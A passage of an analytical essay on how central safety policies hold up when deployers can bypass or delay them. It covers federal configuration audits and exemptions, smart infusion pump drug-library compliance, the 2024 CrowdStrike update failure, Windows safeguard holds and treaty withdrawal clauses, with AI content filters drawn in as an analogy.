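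Compliance was lower on servers. DHS OIG selected ten for testing and found compliance of 85% to 97% on those running Windows, but only 33% to 81% on those running Unix or Linux. One plausible reason is that office computers are much alike, while servers often run specialised applications that a standard setting might break. HSToday's *Summary of Selected DHS Components That Did Not Consistently Restrict Access* describes a later audit, which found that three of the department's agencies had left out some required settings for fear of disrupting their operations.

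The date of an inspection may also affect its result. DHS OIG (2016) found that the department's monthly scores for authorising systems and fixing known weaknesses peaked around the annual reporting season in July and August, then fell. Those scores don't cover configuration settings, but a settings audit held in the same month every year could miss a similar decline.

### Exemptions accumulate unless they expire

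A reconciliation loop has to allow some exemptions. In October 2008 the IRS installed 102 of the federal settings on its computers, and within days the application that certifies tax refunds began to fail. The project team had never tested the application because it was missing from their list. TIGTA reports that the IRS avoided financial penalties only because the team could reverse the settings on the application users' computers. A loop with no exemptions would have reapplied those settings at its next run, causing the application to fail again.

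But exemptions can accumulate. Suppose 2% of the deployments without an exemption gain one each month, and exemptions never expire. After n months the exempt share is 1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>, which is about 70% after five years.

Now suppose each exemption lapses after 12 months. In the long run, the number of new exemptions each month matches the number that lapse. If x is the exempt share, then

x = 0.02 × 12 × (1 − x)

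which gives x = 0.24/1.24, or about 19%. If officials renewed half of the exemptions each time they came up, the average exemption would last two years and the share would be about 32%. If they renewed all of them, the expiry date would make no difference.

These figures are also illustrative. Deployers with serious problems would probably ask for exemptions early, so the growth might slow. But the model shows why frequent checks are not enough. If 70% of deployments are exempt and the control is restored daily in the rest, it works in only about 30% of the fleet. A compliance report that leaves out exempt deployments would still show 99% compliance.

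Homeland Security's scoring method has the same problem. An agency in the department should score 100% if it documents its deviations and applies all the other settings. The score is a fair test of whether the agency followed the rules, but it doesn't show how many protections are missing.

GAO found that OMB's guidance didn't make clear whether agencies could deviate permanently from the federal rules, and most agencies had some permanent deviations. Agencies also usually approved deviations one at a time, without assessing their combined risk. For example, short passwords, open network access and wireless connections may each be tolerable alone, but together they make a break-in much easier.

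Setting an expiry date also requires better records than some central offices kept. Treasury OIG's *Treasury's Federal Desktop Core Configuration Deviation Tracking Process Is Inadequate* (2009) describes an office that collected each bureau's number of deviations every month but did not record which settings they concerned, why the bureau needed them or when it expected to fix them. One bureau had reported 11, and the inspectors could confirm the number but not what the deviations were. The office couldn't tell whether they were the same 11 as the month before.

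Sometimes noncompliant settings have no waiver on file. FEDagent's *OIG Finds Cyber Lapses at TSA, CBP, Agencies Addressing Concerns* reports that Customs and Border Protection had none for its noncompliant settings, although inspectors judged its overall compliance rate effective.

### What a machine can promise

The computer scientist Mark Burgess created CFEngine, a tool for managing computer systems, in 1993. He later developed promise theory, which describes how such systems work when no central body can control them. A promise is a declared intention that others can check, and each party can promise only its own behaviour. A machine's promise is what someone has set it up to do, so the term doesn't imply that machines have minds.

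In the audit log example, the central server can promise to publish the policy, but it can't promise that a thousand other servers will keep their logs on. Each of those servers can promise to fetch the policy, apply it and report the result. Publishing has no effect on a machine that hasn't promised to accept the policy. CFEngine follows this design. A program on each machine fetches the policy and corrects that machine's settings locally, and it can keep using its last copy if it loses contact with the centre.

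Head office can often impose a setting because it has the administrator's password. Burgess's approach would still treat this as a promise, since the machine obeys remote commands only because someone configured it to, and a person with enough local control can undo that configuration. The distinction between imposing a setting and relying on a promise makes little practical difference to a company that owns its servers and gives nobody else control of them. It matters much more to a vendor whose software runs on a customer's machines, or to the IRS, where administrators throughout the organisation could change the settings.

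When the centre can't impose a policy, promise theory helps mainly by separating the steps that can fail. A count of the machines that received a policy shows only that the centre published it as promised. The centre also needs evidence that each machine applied the policy, and it should treat a missing report as a possible failure. The failed updates at the IRS went unnoticed because nobody followed up when installation didn't succeed. However, promise theory doesn't predict how often machines will fail to apply a policy as promised, and it gives their owners no reason to make such promises.

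The Interior Department had spent $960,000 on central logging and alerts, but by July 2009 four of its offices, including the Minerals Management Service, had connected none of their systems. According to the department's Office of Inspector General, when department staff asked the bureau's representative why at a meeting, the representative answered, "We don't want you to have that information." Without sending inspectors, the department couldn't tell whether the bureau's settings were good or bad.

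## Hospital infusion pumps: a central drug library that nurses can bypass

An infusion pump delivers a drug or fluid into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse programs. A misplaced decimal point can mean ten times the intended dose, so most US hospitals use "smart" pumps, whose software checks each dose against the limits in a drug library. A committee of pharmacists and clinicians typically writes the library, and the hospital sends it to every pump. The committee is the central authority and each ward is a deployer, although in practice each nurse decides whether to use the library. The pumps log those decisions, so the hospital can count bypasses without sending an inspector to every ward.

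Suppose the library gives a drug a soft limit of 10 units an hour and a hard limit of 20. A nurse who enters 12 gets an alert but can override it by confirming the dose. A nurse who enters 100 can't override the alert and has to change the dose or stop using the library. Some pumps also give an alert when a nurse changes the rate of a running infusion by more than a set percentage, and the nurse can override that too.

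Nurses can bypass the drug library by choosing basic mode, where they type in the rate and the pump doesn't check it against the library's limits. A nurse who reaches a hard limit can therefore cancel the infusion and restart it in basic mode.

A nurse who uses basic mode bypasses the drug library for only one infusion and has to choose again for the next. Inertia therefore probably explains less of the library's use than of Microsoft's retention figures, though habit may matter a good deal.

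### How often nurses use the library

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Nurses used the drug library for 96% of them. This share, called compliance, ranged from 73% to 99% across the 99 sets of data the institutions sent. All the researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. The institutions had all joined a programme for analysing their pump data, so they probably watched compliance more closely than most hospitals do.

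Other hospitals did much worse. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *‘Smart’ IV pumps could save hundreds of lives each year* describes a study of two large English hospital trusts, where nurses used the library for only 45% of 745,170 infusions in a year. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) reports 87% compliance across about 370,000 infusion starts over three years in a newborn intensive care unit in Cincinnati.

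The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US patient-safety organisation, recommends that hospitals keep compliance above 95% and check it every month. It calls its recommendations "realistic" in *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Hospitals* (2024). Staff at UCSF, a university medical centre in San Francisco, quoted the 95% target in a proposal for improving their own pumps, after finding compliance of 19.5% on one type of pump over three months. In the Baxter study, 77 of the 99 datasets reached 95%.

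Nurses often have a practical reason for bypassing the drug library. Nurses in Cincinnati told Melton and colleagues that it included too few of the fluids they were using. In *Organizational, cultural, and psychological determinants of smart infusion pump work arounds*, Dunford, Perrigino and Tucker (2017) studied nurses at three health systems. The nurses mostly liked the pumps. They sometimes had to work around the library because it lacked a drug, but time pressure and poor training were more common causes of workarounds.

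The equipment seems to matter as well. *Intravenous Smart Pump Drug Library Compliance* (2018), a study of 44 hospitals, found that compliance varied with the type of pump. It was also higher where the library had more profiles, which are separate sets of limits for different kinds of ward or patient. These are only correlations, but they suggest a hospital with low compliance shouldn't assume its nurses are careless.

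A compliance figure, like the adherence formula, doesn't measure the risk in each case. In research by Schnock and colleagues, cited in the nursing journal American Nurse, nurses gave 8% of medications without the software. Most of these were maintenance fluids, which keep a patient hydrated, and the researchers reported no harm. A hospital could miss the 95% target because nurses give maintenance fluids in basic mode, or meet it even though they give some of its most dangerous drugs that way.

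### New limits can take weeks to arrive

A nurse can use the library every time and still be working with old limits. *Tracking the Progress of Wireless Infusion Pump Drug Library Updates* (Hsu, DeLaurentis and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-step update on one widely used make of pump. The pump first receives the new library and holds it as pending, and only later installs it. A pump can't receive the library while it is switched off. On most pumps, a member of staff must also activate the new library before it is installed, according to *Optimizing the Smart Pump Drug Library Update Process* (Olson and Bouchard, 2024). *Stakeholder perceptions of smart infusion pumps and drug library updates*, a survey of five health systems in Indianapolis, reports that only 18% of respondents knew that a pump might be running without the latest library.

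In *Unintended Patient Safety Risks Due to Wireless Smart Infusion Pump Library Update*, Hsu, Delaurentis and colleagues (2019) measured how long pumps took to update to new drug libraries at three hospitals. The hospitals received 25 new libraries in two years, an average of one every 28.8 days. It took at least six days for half the pumps to update and at least 15 days for 80% to update. At each hospital, nurses programmed at least 16% of infusions with an outdated library.

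These figures roughly fit a simple model in which about 11% of the remaining outdated pumps update each day. Half the fleet is then current after six days and 82% after 15. With a new library every 28.8 days, the average share of outdated pumps is

(1 − 2<sup>−28.8/6</sup>) / ((28.8/6) × ln 2) ≈ 0.29

The share of infusions run on old drug libraries could well be lower than the share of pumps that have them, because pumps in regular use update sooner than pumps in storage.

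Each new central library causes this kind of drift by making every pump out of date at once. If the hospitals had released one every 91 days instead, an average of about 10% of pumps would have been outdated, according to the model. But a wrong limit would have stayed in the library longer. Server administrators hardly face this trade-off, because a reconciliation loop can correct a server within an hour.

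Hospitals can shorten the delay. At Parkview Health, a US hospital group, about 75% of pumps have the new library within 72 hours, according to *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration*. Staff then have to find the rest, which may be in storage, in ambulances or at other sites.

An outdated library causes false alerts, when a dose breaks the old limit but not the new one, and missed alerts, when it breaks only the new one. False-alert rates at the three hospitals were 18%, 24.4% and 27%. The researchers also found two missed alerts, one for an infusion of the sedative propofol and one for potassium chloride, which can stop the heart in overdose.

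The shares for library use and updating multiply, as in the adherence formula. If the hospitals in the Baxter study had the same update delays, at most about 81% (0.96 × 0.84) of their infusions ran with an up-to-date library. This is only an illustration, because the two studies cover different hospitals and probably different pumps.

### Did the nurse ignore a good limit or correct a bad one?

Nurses in the Baxter study overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts and 97.8% of alerts about rate changes. One explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who have seen dozens of pointless warnings stop reading them and eventually dismiss one that matters. But a nurse may also have been right to override an alert because the limit didn't suit the patient.

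The override rate doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Suppose two wards each get 1,000 alerts, 50 of them for real errors. Nurses on the first ward read every alert and stop 40 infusions, all of which have real errors. Nurses on the second ward read none and stop 40 infusions at random, which on average catches two errors. Both wards override 96% of their alerts.

Souza and colleagues found no significant difference in override rates between hospitals that met the 95% compliance target and hospitals that missed it. They also counted "good catches", alerts after which the nurse changed the programming instead of overriding, and found roughly one for every 34.5 infusions run with the library. However, they counted every hard-limit alert as a good catch, and these made up 68% of the total. Some of those nurses may have switched to basic mode and given the same dose.

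Reviewing individual alerts gives better evidence. Melton and colleagues examined 20 of the 160 infusions that the Cincinnati pumps had stopped for exceeding a hard maximum. Fifteen involved a real discrepancy. In the other five, nurses had apparently entered a high rate on purpose to fill the tubing with the drug faster before an urgent infusion.

Some of the doses that the pumps blocked were many times the hard maximum, including one at 29 times, and clinical judgement is unlikely to explain them. Many soft-limit alerts, however, were for doses only 20% to 50% above the limit. Melton and colleagues suggest that small changes to such limits could remove many alerts while still catching large overdoses.

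Alerts also clustered on unusual patients. In one month, a single patient accounted for 75% of the unit's alerts, nearly all for a sedative and a strong painkiller. Patients like this were often near the end of life, and doctors had raised their doses of these drugs far above normal. The overrides were probably right, but the repeated alerts may make a real mistake with the same patient easier to miss.

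Nurses in Cincinnati overrode 71.4% of alerts in 2014 and 76.4% in 2016. A change in the mix of alerts could explain this rise more simply than Melton and colleagues' suggestion that nurses may have become less sensitive to alerts. In their data, alerts about doses above the soft maximum grew from 40% of all alerts to 77%, and nurses overrode 79% of them. Most of the others were about doses below the soft minimum, and nurses overrode only 65% of those. If nurses had overridden each kind at its three-year average rate, the change in the mix alone would have raised the overall rate from about 70% to 76%.

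There is some evidence of alert fatigue elsewhere. *High-alert medication administration and intravenous smart pumps* found no significant difference in override rates between high-alert medications, where a mistake can do the most harm, and other drugs. Careful nurses would presumably override fewer alerts about the more dangerous drugs. But the same result could arise if the limits for those drugs were so tight that most alerts were pointless.

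The false alerts in Hsu and colleagues' study are easier to judge. When a dose breaks only a limit that the hospital has already replaced, overriding the alert is correct under the hospital's current standard. Researchers can find such cases in the logs without knowing anything about the patient.

For other overrides, somebody has to check what the patient should have received. *Frequency and severity of smart pump infusion errors in PICUs* compared pump settings with medication orders at the bedside in an Irish children's intensive care unit, then used agreed definitions to separate real errors from other discrepancies. This took 27 days and covered 1,023 infusions. The Baxter study could count 13.7 million because it didn't have to decide whether any of them was right.

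### What raised library use

The clearest gains came from updating the library. *Optimizing the Use of Dose Error Reduction Software on Intravenous Infusion Pumps* (Hughes, Cole and colleagues, 2024) describes a children's hospital that combined library updates with training and compliance reports for each unit. Over 25 months, compliance rose from 46% to 78%. Alerts fell from 15.9 per 100 infusions to 6.4 after the first round of changes, and eventually to 3.9. Hughes and colleagues report that the library updates produced the largest improvement in both figures.

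Nurses can also report problems with the library to the centre. *Pharmacy-driven performance improvement initiative to increase compliance with intravenous smart pump drug* (Abboudi, Baron and colleagues, 2023) describes a large urban teaching hospital that added a tool for this to the medication record. The tool produced the most pronounced improvement of any change tried there. Still, the share of infusions run with the library on rose only from 77% to 83% in about two years, well short of the 95% goal. That increase amounted to about 109,000 more infusions a year with the library on.

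Feedback works faster if it arrives while the infusion is still running. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review, describes a system that immediately alerted pharmacists and nurses to infusions outside the library. All six intensive care units that used it reached 100% compliance, while other departments bypassed the library 34% of the time. Intensive care differs from other wards in many ways, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the system.

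Before-and-after projects have a similar problem. Hospitals tend to start one when compliance is unusually bad, change several things together, and publish if it goes well. American Nurse mentions a community hospital that raised compliance from 3% to 98% in three years through education, audits and a better library, but other hospitals can't tell which of the three to copy. Hughes and colleagues plotted weekly figures over several years, which makes it easier to see whether an improvement followed a particular change. But alerts fall whether a hospital corrects its limits or loosens them, so a project that measures only compliance and alerts could report success while more overdoses get through.

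Hospitals can also make the library easier to use than basic mode. When a hospital links its pumps to the electronic patient record, the record sends the order to the pump, so the nurse no longer has to type it in. *Collaboration to Remove Barriers to Pump Integration With the Electronic Health Record* (2024) reports on seven hospitals that asked staff what stopped them from using this link and then fixed the problems. Use of the link rose from 79.4% to 91.8%, and use of the pumps' safety software from 84.7% to 93.6%. ISMP now recommends such links alongside the library, according to ECRI's *Three new best practices in the 2024-2025 targeted medication safety best practices*.

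Linking pumps to patient records can also prevent errors that the library can't detect. If a doctor orders 5 units an hour and the nurse types 8, a soft limit of 10 produces no alert. *Smart Pump Interoperability in a Pediatric Hospital* (VanHorn, 2024) says this risk remains when a hospital uses only the library. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, cites a 2013 study by ECRI, a patient-safety organisation. The study estimated that the library software could have prevented 28% of infusion errors, and found that linking pumps to patient records could have averted 75% of the problems reported.

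## The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 and the right to delay a central update

One advantage of new drug libraries spreading slowly is that a faulty one would too. Customers of CrowdStrike, a US security company, had no such protection on 19 July 2024, when the company sent a faulty update to their Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

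The CrowdStrike failure is probably the best argument for letting deployers detach from a central safety policy, or at least postpone changes to it. The computers crashed because they promptly installed the update CrowdStrike sent them, not because any customer had neglected or bypassed anything. A customer able to wait two hours before installing it would have avoided the crash.

### Two kinds of update, and a delay for only one

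CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer. The sensor monitors what other programs do, such as which files they change, and can stop programs that behave like malware. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early to catch malware that does the same. A fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two ways of updating this protection. New versions of the sensor contain code. CrowdStrike tried each version on its own computers, then on those of early adopters, before offering it to everyone. Customers could then run the latest version or stay one or two versions behind.

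The company also sent out small files of detection rules, called Rapid Response Content, which the existing sensor used to detect new attack techniques. It classed these files as configuration data, not code. After a program called the Content Validator checked them, CrowdStrike released them to all customers at once. A customer who kept the sensor on its servers two versions behind therefore got new rules as soon as everyone else.

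Running an older version of the sensor wouldn't have helped much, because the flaw had been there since version 7.11, released in February. Mount Holyoke College's guide for staff, *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates*, explains that a computer one version behind usually has software not much more than 30 days old. At that pace, a computer two versions behind in July would still have had version 7.11 or later.

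### What the faulty file did

Version 7.11 added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the method's definition allowed each rule to test 21 values, but the sensor supplied only 20. This made no difference for months because every rule, like the automated tests, used a wildcard for the 21st value. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look for that value.

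On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a real pattern for the 21st value. The validator checked the file as if the sensor would supply 21 values, and passed it. When the sensor tried to read the missing value, it read memory past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had not tested the new rules in a working sensor before releasing them. It relied on the validator, on a stress test from March, and on four earlier releases that had caused no trouble. But those releases were weak evidence, because none of them had used the 21st value.

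The company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Computers that were offline throughout were not affected. The release came just after midnight in New York, when many American office laptops were presumably off, while servers that run all night were on.

Repairs took much longer. A central authority can usually correct a bad policy by sending out a better one, but some of these computers crashed on every restart, before they could download the corrected file. Staff had to delete the bad file by hand, and they might first need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. About 99% of the sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

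Gizmodo cites an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines says it cancelled 7,000 flights and lost $550 million. Stempel reported in *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) that disruptions at other airlines eased faster. Some of Delta's losses may therefore have had causes specific to Delta.

Delta sued CrowdStrike. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike installed the update "contrary to Delta's election not to receive automatic updates". In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass, but had not yet decided whether the allegations were true. If Delta's choice covered only new versions of the sensor, the two companies may have understood the same setting differently. A central authority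 that offers a right to delay should therefore list the kinds of update the right doesn't cover.

### Staged release and customer control

CrowdStrike now releases detection rules in stages. A new rule goes first to a small group of computers, called a canary group. If nothing goes wrong, CrowdStrike sends it to successively larger groups, called rings, pausing after each step to collect data on crashes, false alarms and performance. It can withdraw the rule at any point. Staged release would very likely have limited the July failure to the first group, since computers began crashing soon after they received the file.

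Customers also have more control. CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, a technical reference, lists the choices for each of four categories of content:

- **Early access.** The computers get new content before most customers do, which suits test machines.
- **General release.** The computers get it with everyone else, or after a delay of up to 72 hours.
- **Pause.** The computers stop getting new content in that category. CrowdStrike doesn't allow this for content it calls system-critical.
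- **Pin.** The computers stay on one chosen version.

The reference lists pinning for all four categories, including system-critical content. A customer who can't pause that category can apparently freeze it by pinning. The 72-hour delay ends automatically, but the reference gives no expiry date for a pin, so pins could accumulate like the server exemptions that never expire.

CrowdStrike also discourages long delays in updating the sensor software. According to Mount Holyoke College's guide, the company recommends staying within two versions of the latest for coverage under its breach warranty. A customer can fall further behind, but may lose some financial protection.

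CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that the sensor can now detect repeated crashes and enter a safe mode. That should make a bad update easier to repair, whether or not the customer had delayed it.

Microsoft also tightened its rules for vendors of Windows security software. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) explains that vendors must release updates gradually through deployment rings, monitor the results and test their incident response plans. Since 1 April 2025, antivirus companies have had to meet these rules to keep the right to sign their Windows drivers, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). CrowdStrike reports that it meets all of them. WatchGuard, another vendor, has published its procedures in *Microsoft AMDR* to show that it complies. The rules govern vendors, and Microsoft's summary doesn't mention any right for customers to delay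 an update.

The same version of the rules still applied in mid-2026. Microsoft has since made it easier for security products to work outside the kernel, where a fault should crash only the product and not Windows. Microsoft's *What's next* announced on 17 November 2026 that the system for this was generally available on Windows 11, and listed CrowdStrike's Falcon as due to adopt it in the first quarter of 2027. But CrowdStrike describes the new system as an addition to its kernel protection, so a faulty update might still crash a computer.

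### How long should a customer wait?

Delay protects a customer against a bad update but leaves it exposed for longer to the threat the update addresses. CrowdStrike argues that its rules have to arrive quickly because attackers move quickly. Microsoft has also sped up some of its protection. *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Microsoft began separating updates to the detection software in Defender, its rival to CrowdStrike's product, from the monthly Windows updates. Organisations that install updates by hand have to add the new package to their routine, so any that miss the announcement could fall behind without choosing to.

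To compare the two risks, suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and one update in 1,000 is faulty. A faulty update crashes every computer that installs it, at a cost of $500 each, and the vendor withdraws it after 78 minutes. Each hour that an update is missing, an attacker has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting in and doing $5 million of damage.

Installing at once then has an expected cost of 0.001 × $500,000 = $500 per update. Waiting costs $5,000,000/100,000 = $50 an hour.

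| Delay | Expected loss from faulty updates | Expected loss from attacks | Total per update |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| 1 hour | $500 | $50 | $550 |
| 2 hours | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| 8 hours | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| 24 hours | $0 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 72 hours | $0 | $3,600 | $3,600 |

All the inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A delay helps only if it is longer than the time the vendor needs to discover the fault, and any further delay only adds exposure. In this example, a one-hour delay is worse than none, two hours is the best choice in the table, and anything over ten hours is worse than installing at once.

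The best delay depends on the company and the threat. For an airline that loses ten times as much in a crash, even 72 hours would be better than no delay, though two hours would still be best. If attackers were already using the technique and the hourly risk were 100 times higher, a two-hour wait would cost $10,000 and avoid an expected loss of only $500. A single delay for every update would therefore suit some cases badly. The vendor probably knows more about how urgent an update is, and the customer knows more about what a crash would cost.

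The calculation also holds only if somebody else installs the update first. If every customer waited two hours, the crashes would simply start two hours later. Staged release solves this problem because the vendor chooses who goes first, but it also weakens the case for waiting. If the vendor's early rings caught 90% of faulty updates, installing the updates that passed immediately would have an expected cost of $50, compared with $100 for a two-hour delay. Customers would still need evidence that the staging worked. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike's customers might reasonably have assumed, wrongly, that it staged every update.

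The example counts only the company's own losses. If a break-in did another $5 million of damage to people whose data the company held, each hour of delay would cost $100 in total, and the break-even point would fall from ten hours to five. A company that ignored those people would wait too long. The same problem arises with an AI filter that protects the public more than the deployer.

A faulty AI filter would also be harder to notice than a crash. If an update made the insurer's filter block a tenth of its accident reports, the filter might seem to be working normally until someone read the blocked files. That could take days, so a two-hour delay would not help. But the claims department's computers would still work, so its administrator could switch the filter off once someone spotted the fault. For AI filters, the CrowdStrike case therefore supports a quick way to suspend a bad update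 at least as much as a right to delay every update.

### An override that resets itself

Any right to suspend a control creates the risk that people will forget to restore it. Windows safeguard holds are one answer, although in this case Microsoft is the one holding back the update. When Microsoft finds that a new version of Windows causes serious trouble on certain devices, it stops offering them the upgrade until it has verified a fix. One such hold concerned a problem with fingerprint sensors.

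An administrator who wants the upgrade anyway can turn on the policy "Disable safeguards for Feature Updates". Microsoft recommends this only for testing and warns that it overrides every hold, not just the one the administrator has looked into. So an administrator who uses it to get past a hold for a fingerprint reader problem might also lose protection against a fault that deletes data.

Overriding a hold can be reasonable. A device sometimes stays on hold after Microsoft has fixed the problem, most often because the organisation's own network inspection interferes with the messages that would release it. Overriding the hold is then much like a nurse overriding a dose limit that the hospital has already replaced.

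The override lasts for one upgrade. After the device installs the new version of Windows, the policy goes back to "Not configured" and the holds apply again. Microsoft says it does this so that an administrator is "consciously disabling" the protection for each new version.

A permanent opt-out keeps the protection off through every later upgrade, even if the original reason has disappeared or the administrator who chose it has left. The self-resetting override restores the protection unless an administrator opts out again. The inertia that probably helped Microsoft keep customers on its login defaults therefore also helps keep safeguard holds in force, even after someone has opted out.

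The override resets when an upgrade succeeds rather than on a set date. That suits an exception made for one particular upgrade, because the administrator doesn't have to guess how long it will take. But if the upgrade never succeeds, the override presumably stays on. An organisation's management software might also turn the override back on after each upgrade, and then nobody would be making the conscious choice that Microsoft wants.

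Microsoft's guidance gives no figures for how many administrators override the holds, or how many do so again for the next version. The second figure would be especially useful because it would show whether having to choose again changes what administrators do. A safeguard hold is also fairly easy to restore, since by then the device already has the upgrade its administrator wanted. Resetting an AI filter would probably be less effective if the filter still interfered with a department's work.

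## Treaty withdrawal clauses and how often states use them

A state that withdraws from a treaty is like a deployer that opts out of a central policy, and its withdrawal leaves a public record. The comparison is loose because states usually help write the treaties they join, while Microsoft's customers don't write its login rules.

### What an exit clause contains

An exit clause lets a state leave a treaty for good. Article 27 of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, is a fairly typical one. A state can withdraw at any time once the protocol has been in force for it for three years, by giving written notice to the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records. The withdrawal takes effect one year after the depositary receives the notice, or later if the state prefers. Canada was the first country to use this clause, in 2011 (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger,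 2020, *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*).

During the three-year waiting period, a new member can't give notice. The one-year notice period runs from a state's formal notice to its departure. The Paris Agreement, a later climate treaty, has the same two periods, and they once made a withdrawal almost meaningless. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it could not do so until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election, and it was back in after 107 days (Huikuri and Shim 2024, *Never Let Me Go*). When the United States gave notice again in January 2025, its waiting period had expired, so it was out a year later.

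Some clauses are much stricter. The Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws. Huikuri and Shim coded 2,536 investment treaties between pairs of states and found some that allow termination only during a set window. A government that misses the window stays bound for another term, so inaction keeps the treaty in force, much as it keeps Microsoft's login defaults in place.

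Few withdrawal clauses require a state to justify leaving. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes a typical notice as a letter of two or three paragraphs that gives a date and no reasons. Arms control treaties are the main exception. The US–Soviet treaty on missile defences allowed withdrawal only if "extraordinary events" had endangered a country's supreme interests, but the withdrawing country decided whether that had happened.

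Other treaties have no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can't withdraw from one of these unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Some states have left anyway, though the missing clause made their withdrawal legally doubtful. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization around 1950. Helfer notes that they all returned within a few years and agreed to treat their absence as a pause in participation.

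### How often states leave

Helfer collected notices of withdrawal from multilateral treaties (those among three or more states) from the UN and other bodies that keep such records. Between 1945 and 2004 there were 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications, the formal acts by which states accept treaties, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Of 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5%) had at least one withdrawal. Withdrawals and ratifications both increased over the decades, and the rate of withdrawal stayed level or fell slightly.

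Helfer infers from the small number of abandoned treaties that states often leave the same treaty. This is plausible, but the two figures aren't fully comparable, because the 1,547 withdrawals include some from treaties as old as 1900, while the 191 treaties all date from after 1945.

Older treaties were also much more likely than recent ones to have had a withdrawal. Of the treaties concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14% had at least one. Some of these treaties were probably obsolete, and states had also had more than 50 years to leave them.

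Some withdrawals don't reduce a state's commitments. In the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, ratifying a revised convention can automatically withdraw a state from the old one. Microsoft's retention figures can mislead in the same way, because some customers left its security defaults to set up stricter rules.

Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, separates unilateral exits, in which one state leaves while the others remain bound, from coordinated ones. Only 572 of the 1,430 withdrawals in Schmidt's data were unilateral. Two other studies differ in scope. Bang-Jensen (2022), in *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, searched a century of treaties in the UN's archive, while von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted only departures from formal organisations with at least three member states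 and a secretariat.

| Study | What it counts | Period | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Helfer | Multilateral treaties with an exit clause | 1945–2004 | 1,547 |
| Schmidt | Multilateral treaties registered with the UN | 1945–2010 | 1,430 (572 unilateral) |
| Bang-Jensen | Treaties in the UN's archive | 1919–2019 | More than 4,800 |
| von Borzyskowski and Vabulas | International organisations | 1914–2022 | 387 |

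Schmidt's data contain 74,255 ratifications, or about 130 for every unilateral exit. By any of these counts, leaving is uncommon but not extraordinary.

### Why the counts don't show what a clause does

Helfer's data can't show whether a right to leave increases membership. They exclude withdrawals from treaties that forbid exit or have no exit clause, so there is no comparison group.

Suppose treaties with an exit clause attracted 60 members on average and lost two, while treaties without one attracted 40 and lost none. The clause might then be well worth having, but Helfer's data would include the two departures and not the 20 extra members.

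Adding the missing treaties would help only a little, because negotiators choose the clause to suit the treaty. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined a random sample of 142 treaties. Helfer reports in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that 60% had an exit clause. Almost all the human rights treaties had one, but more than half of the security treaties didn't. Simply comparing membership in treaties with and without exit clauses would therefore partly compare human rights treaties with security treaties. The 60% figure may also not hold for treaties with more than two members, because most of the sample was between two states, where one side's exit ends the treaty for both.

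Koremenos and Nau found that the length of each period also depends on the problem the treaty addresses. Notice periods tend to be longer where each state could gain by cheating while the others complied. With a fishing quota, for instance, a long notice period gives the other countries time to respond before the departing country starts overfishing. Waiting periods tend to be longer where a government may be tempted to break its own promise. If it has promised not to seize foreign factories, a long waiting period stops it from leaving as soon as investors have built them.

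### Does an easy exit bring in more members?

The main argument for an easy exit is that it works like insurance. Governments risk less by joining, so more of them may join, and they may also agree to do more.

But members may also leave as soon as the treaty becomes inconvenient. Helfer adds that even states that want to cooperate have less reason to invest in compliance if they expect others to leave. A country is unlikely to scrap half its fishing fleet under a quota treaty if its neighbour can leave next spring.

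Making exit difficult may discourage states that were never serious from joining, but it may also put off cautious ones, and members who can't leave may start breaking the rules instead. In the adherence formula, a strict exit clause could raise retention while lowering coverage or operation in fact.

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, set out the insurance argument as a model. In its simplest version, a weak state gains θ by joining an organisation. The stronger members can then outvote it and adopt a policy that takes x from it. If it has no right to leave, leaving anyway costs it w, for instance in legal disputes and lost reputation. The weak state therefore stays as long as

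θ − x ≥ −w

so the stronger members can raise x as far as θ + w. If θ is 10 and w is 4, they can take 14. That leaves the weak state with −4, and it would have been better off not joining. If it can leave at no cost, it stays only while θ − x ≥ 0, and the others can take no more than 10. A veto would protect it better still, since it could block the policy and keep the whole 10.

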